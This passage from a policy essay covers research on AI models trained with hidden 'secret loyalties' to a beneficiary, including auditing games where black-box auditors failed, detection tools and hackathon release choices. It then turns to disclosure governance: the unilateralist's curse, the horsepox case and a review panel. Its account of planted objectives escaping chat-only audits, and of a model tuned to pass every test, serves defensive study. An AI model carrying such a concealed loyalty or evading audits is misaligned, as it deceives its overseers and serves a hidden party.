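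Three of the teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Some of the successful work used interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model to find out what it represents. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

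A regulator can use this result without knowing how to build the model. It suggests that an outside auditor who is only allowed to chat with a company's system could easily miss a planted objective and should ask for deeper access. Four teams are too few to show how often auditors with deeper access would succeed, and the researchers who planted the objective were not trying to defeat their colleagues the way a real plotter would.

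The exercise also shows that a useful test doesn't need a politically dangerous objective. Auditors can practice on a model that tries to get high scores from a scoring system, and such a model would be of little use to someone planning a coup. But a method that detects an unusual preference for chocolate may not detect loyalty to a president. Researchers could develop tools on models with harmless objectives first, then use a smaller number of restricted models to check whether the tools also detect loyalties.

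Researchers have already used models with planted flaws to develop several detection tools. Earlier Anthropic work found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could identify "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when they meet a hidden trigger. At the July event, 2vane's *LoyalLens* reported perfectly separating secretly loyal models from clean ones, even on prompts unrelated to the beneficiary. This is early evidence for Lamerton and Roger's suggestion that tests with access to a model's internals might succeed where their own tests had failed.

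The tool is still far from being a practical audit. It works for one beneficiary at a time, and its results for one do not carry over to another. It also needs a clean model that is almost identical to the suspect one. A company might have an earlier version to compare, but that version would also differ in many ways unrelated to a secret loyalty.

Clean models are worth releasing alongside loyal ones because they let auditors measure false alarms and give an attacker practically nothing. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor complete information about the loyalty, it got loyal-looking answers from the smallest clean model in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version they had made loyal. Without the clean model for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken ordinary bad behaviour for a secret loyalty. Even with a much better test that wrongly flags only 5% of clean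 models, a company that checks 200 models, one of them secretly loyal, will have about ten false alarms to investigate.

This work can protect people only if the results reach those who train and buy AI systems. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* says the organisation intends to turn its experiments into measures that AI companies and governments can adopt, and has begun doing so with collaborators. That is better than relying on security teams to read the paper.

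### The rules of a weekend event

The July hackathon is a useful test of responsible disclosure because many people were making sensitive things quickly. Its tracks included building secretly loyal models and studying which attacks are feasible, as well as detection and defence. The Montréal page covers the schedule and how to take part, but has no rules for releasing results.

2vane published the detection tool but withheld the code for making loyal models, pending the organisers' review under "the sprint's dual-use policy". The beneficiaries in that project are fictional. The public version includes a demonstration on artificial data, which shows that the software runs but can't show that it detects a loyalty. Anyone who wants to repeat the main result has to request the withheld code or find suitable models elsewhere.

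Another entrant, xero91, made nearly the opposite choice in *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, releasing ten loyal models with a clean counterpart for each. xero91 reports that the code and full method are public too. The release leaves out only the beneficiaries' names. As with Lamerton and Roger's paper, an attacker doesn't need the names. Their absence hinders defenders more, because people building a detector can't check whether it has identified the right beneficiary.

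The two projects could complement each other. 2vane's tool needs pairs of loyal and clean models, and xero91 has published ten pairs. In principle, somebody could test the tool on those pairs without using either project's method for making models. The author in the forum exchange had this in mind.

The organisers released models for entrants to investigate. Alamerton, in *sl-organism-c-7b*, deliberately says almost nothing about what the model does, because entrants are meant to find out. Users have to log in, share their contact details and accept that access is only for participants and safety researchers, who must not deploy the model. The page showed 1,562 downloads in a month. Some were probably repeat or automated, but a count that high illustrates the difference between accepting conditions on a web page and having somebody check who you are. A light check seems proportionate for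 a small model with a narrow loyalty, and it also warns people who might otherwise build the model into a product by accident.

Apart Research has described stricter rules for an April event. According to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planned to review submissions for information hazards before publication and to restrict code or data that made misuse easier. They also ruled out tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. The July event, by contrast, invited work on attacks. That difference may be reasonable, since a small disloyal model can't start an epidemic, but the organisers could explain it publicly without revealing anything sensitive.

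An older announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, says that Apart applies its Responsible Disclosure Policy to all its events and publications. When one July entrant waits for a review and another publishes everything, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers approved the second release or never saw it. Organisers could prevent this by putting the rules on the registration page and keeping entries in a private workspace until the review is over. A review that begins after the weekend may come too late, because an entrant could already have uploaded the model to a personal account.

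### The institute's own model

The institute should first ask whether it needs to train a model. The ministry's lawyer can correct the clause without one, and the early reader who called the danger far-fetched can read experiments that others have published. The experiment would be more useful if it answered a new question, such as whether the checks that ministries run before accepting an AI system would catch a hidden loyalty.

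If the institute goes ahead, it should make the model loyal to an invented official in an invented ministry. In Part A, it can report in a few sentences that the acceptance checks missed a planted loyalty, so ministries should ask suppliers for evidence about how they trained their systems. The institute can also publish the detection tool, but it should keep a few test models private. Otherwise, a plotter could adjust a model until it passed every available test, and the institute couldn't tell that the tool had become unreliable.

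The institute can give the loyal model and its clean counterpart to researchers and auditors who explain what they want to test, once it has confirmed who they are. The training data should go to fewer people, mainly those who screen data for AI developers. Two outside groups should receive the method so that they can repeat the experiment. If the experiment exposes a specific flaw in one company's training system, the institute should report it, with a disclosure deadline, to the company's security team and to someone outside the chief executive's control.

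Finally, the institute should check what the releases reveal when read together. For example, the tool's instructions might describe the training data to explain why a test is fair, and that description might make the training method obvious. To check this, a colleague who has seen only the public files can try to work out how the institute made the model. If the colleague can do so in an afternoon, the institute has in effect published the method.

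## Deciding together rather than alone

Even if the institute carefully decides to withhold material from its draft, a researcher elsewhere may have noticed the same gap in government contracts and judged it safe to publish. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the action happens more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

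### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose that publishing an analysis would be harmful, with a value of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Several researchers have the analysis, and each estimates the value of publishing it. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher publishes if their own estimate is above 0.

A researcher publishes by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of 16%. If there are N researchers, the chance that at least one publishes is

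P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This gives 58% for five researchers and 82% for ten. The figure rises because the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. This happens even though nobody in the example is reckless or selfish and the estimates are right on average.

Vetoes have the opposite effect. If the analysis has a true value of +1 and any one of five people can block it, the chance that somebody does is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A forum post titled *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* makes the same point. An institute that lets any worried colleague stop a draft will tend to withhold work that it should publish.

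Real researchers' errors are correlated, because people in a small field read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes. The next table shows what happens if an error shared by all five researchers accounts for half or all of the variance in each estimate. The last column shows how often a majority vote would be wrong.

| Errors | At least one of five publishes | At least three of five vote to publish |
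|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Half shared | 41% | 11% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |

The same figures apply to blocking a good analysis. When people share errors, letting each of them act alone is less dangerous, because five similar people have fewer separate chances to be wrong. Voting also helps less, and if all five share every error, their vote is no more reliable than one person's judgment.

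### Remedies when nobody knows who else has the idea

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this, all of which require the researchers to know something about one another.

The most obvious option is to share evidence and reasoning with everyone else who could publish. But the researcher can't ask strangers whether they have also found a particular clause in a particular ministry's contract, because asking would reveal Part B. It is safer to ask about the general type of vulnerability, such as whether anyone is working on conflicting orders in government AI contracts. Since a few organisations produce most of the research on power grabs, a handful of calls would reach most of the people likely to have the same information,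 though not a civil servant who had found the clause independently.

Researchers can also correct for the curse without speaking to anyone. A researcher's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so the researcher should assume that everyone else has considered the analysis and decided not to publish it. If the analysis still seems worth publishing, it probably is. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two researchers should each publish only if they estimate the analysis's value at above 0.54, while four researchers should each publish only if they estimate it at above 1. For four researchers, this cuts the chance that somebody publishes an analysis worth −1 from 50% to 9%. An analysis worth +1 would still be published 94% of the time.

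This correction requires everyone to apply it and to guess how many others have the idea. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case with 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If they all reason perfectly but separately, each person with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper would still appear 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time, so it is much better to talk to the others than to apply the correction alone.

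Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations. The post offers some grounds for hope, citing a study of federal auctions in which companies avoided overbidding impressively well. But a company that bids regularly finds out when it has paid too much, whereas a researcher may never learn whether a publication helped a plotter.

The remaining approach is to follow the group's decision while still disagreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five researchers decide, cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 58% to 16%, though nobody would accept it. A majority vote is better and more acceptable, but the voters have to find one another. American microbiologists coordinated in this way in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different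 organisms until a conference could agree on guidelines the following February.

A researcher who can't find the others can imagine how they would vote and publish only if most of them would probably be in favour. This requires no contact, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. If nobody has published the gap in Part A, it is also hard to tell whether others saw it and held back or never noticed it. The claim-by-claim check of what people already know helps, because an idea that any procurement lawyer would have noticed is more likely to have been considered and deliberately withheld.

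### The horsepox virus

In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before its eradication. Critics objected that the same approach could help someone recreate smallpox.

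In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists, each independently deciding in good faith whether to make the virus. If even one decides to, the virus gets made. If each had a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a worthwhile one, at least one would almost certainly go ahead.

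*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) explains why no group decided beforehand. American rules on dual-use research did not list horsepox among the agents that need review, and they covered only government-funded research. *PLOS One* did have a committee review the paper for security concerns. The committee thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018.

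Two leading journals had already rejected it. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with security, but the sequence shows a weakness of separate reviews. Even if each journal decides as a group, an author needs only one journal to accept. If three journals each have an independent 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author who tries all three has about a 40% chance of getting it published.

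Horsepox was a case of the curse only if publication was harmful, and experts disagreed about that. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. However, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that building such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some people. Noyce and Evans (2018), who synthesized the virus, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that their work showed that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology, a point their critics could also have cited. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas Tonix had a product to develop.

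The case is clearer evidence that review can come too late. Evans had described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and Tonix issued a press release the following March, so by the time the paper came out, people had long known that the synthesis had worked. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* therefore proposes that other scientists advise on such experiments before anyone does them. The equivalent for a policy institute is to ask for a review before anyone writes a Part C.

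### When the group is wrong

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a norm of deference would add to the many obstacles already facing people who want to act alone, such as loyalty to their friends, loss of funding and even prison. The post cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress.

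Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. One reply to this example is that people remember mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Another is that the vote should include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the documents. A commenter on the post adds that many of the people who kept quiet were poor judges of the common good because they had been involved in what the papers revealed.

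This last point limits what a publication review should cover. An engineer who finds evidence that an executive is tampering with a model should not wait for colleagues to vote, because one of them may be part of the plot. Such evidence is a matter for a regulator, a court or the press. Review suits analyses of what somebody could do, where the author has no evidence that anybody is doing it.

How much the curse matters also depends on whether later checks can catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a chemist can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because later tests exist to catch side effects. A published report, by contrast, cannot be recalled. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories.

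Armstrong also criticises scientists who defended risky flu experiments by citing internal reviews and reviewers "with closely aligned priorities". Research on power grabs has the same problem, because the field is so small that almost any expert reviewer will know the author. AI reviewers may not be independent either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents reached full agreement 85% of the time, compared with 51% for human groups in which everybody spoke. The institute can ask a model to look for flaws in a draft, but it should not count five copies of that model as five separate votes.

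People also disagree about whether publishing or withholding should have to be justified. Lentzos wants scientists and publishers to prove that their work is not dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) instead requires a written justification for withholding anything, and treats a gap in that justification as a reason to refuse the restriction. Lentzos's rule would suppress almost all work like Part A, because nobody could prove that it will never help a plotter. Navaie's rule could release Part C just because the written justification was incomplete. A sensible compromise is to presume in favour of publishing a vulnerability class and against publishing a target or a sequence.

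### A review panel for the draft

The institute could ask five people to decide: the retired judge and one of the procurement lawyers who have already read Part B, a scholar of coups, an independent security engineer, and someone from an organisation that has criticised the institute's work. At most two should belong to the small group of researchers who study power grabs, and none should answer to the head of government or the head of an AI company. The lead researcher should probably answer questions without voting, because they gain most from publication, though Navaie would give them a seat.

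*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's board could review a publication itself, check an existing review or commission one from outside. A small institute can't easily maintain its own board, but several institutes could share a panel. The panel might then notice that two institutes had found the same weakness, which they couldn't safely have learned by asking each other. The panel should keep only general descriptions of past drafts, because a complete archive would be a target for theft.

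Members read Parts B and C at the institute and take no copies. Before they discuss the draft, each writes down privately how much good or harm publication would do, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the rest. They then discuss their reasons and vote by secret ballot on a specific proposal for each part:

- **Part A:** publish it now, with the model clause.
- **Part B:** send it to the four chosen recipients, on the 90-day timetable.
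- **Part C:** keep it out of every version, and delete it after a year unless a defender has needed it.

The required majority determines whether the panel more often releases harmful drafts or withholds good ones. These figures again assume independent errors and true values of −1 for a harmful draft and +1 for a good one.

| Votes needed to publish | Harmful draft published | Good draft blocked |
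|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring four votes instead of three stops about 3 more of every 100 harmful drafts but also blocks about 15 more of every 100 good ones. If harmful and good drafts are equally common, the fourth vote is worthwhile only if publishing a harmful draft is more than about five times as bad as blocking a good one. That is doubtful for Part A, so three votes should be enough. Three are also enough for sending Part B privately, because the institute can still decide later whether to publish it. Printing any of Part C, or naming the ministry in public before the contract is corrected, should require four. The panel would also have to approve in advance the rule for what happens to Part B on day 90, including the judge's role.

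The panel should have 30 days to decide. If it doesn't decide in time, the institute publishes Part A and keeps the rest private. Without this rule, a single member could block Part A by never being available to meet.

Navaie's form is a good way to record what the panel withholds. It covers who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or restricted access would help, how much to release, and when to reconsider. Navaie also wants the reviewers to sign a public log, so that they take care and critics know whom to challenge. But names could help someone trying to steal the material, so the notice about Part B listed its readers only by role. The institute could publish the names of a pool of ten reviewers without revealing which five had read a particular draft.

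An author who loses can appeal once, with a new argument or a fact that the panel missed. Under Navaie's standard, appeals go to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. Replacing three of the panel's five members meets this standard and exposes the file to only three more people. If only authors could appeal, the panel's rejections could be overturned but not its approvals. Reviewers who voted against publication should therefore have the same right, and the institute should wait a week before publishing anything so that they have time to appeal.

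The author may say publicly that the panel was wrong, without revealing what it withheld. But the author should agree before the review not to offer the withheld parts to another institute if the appeal fails, since an author who could keep trying new panels would eventually find one that approved their release.
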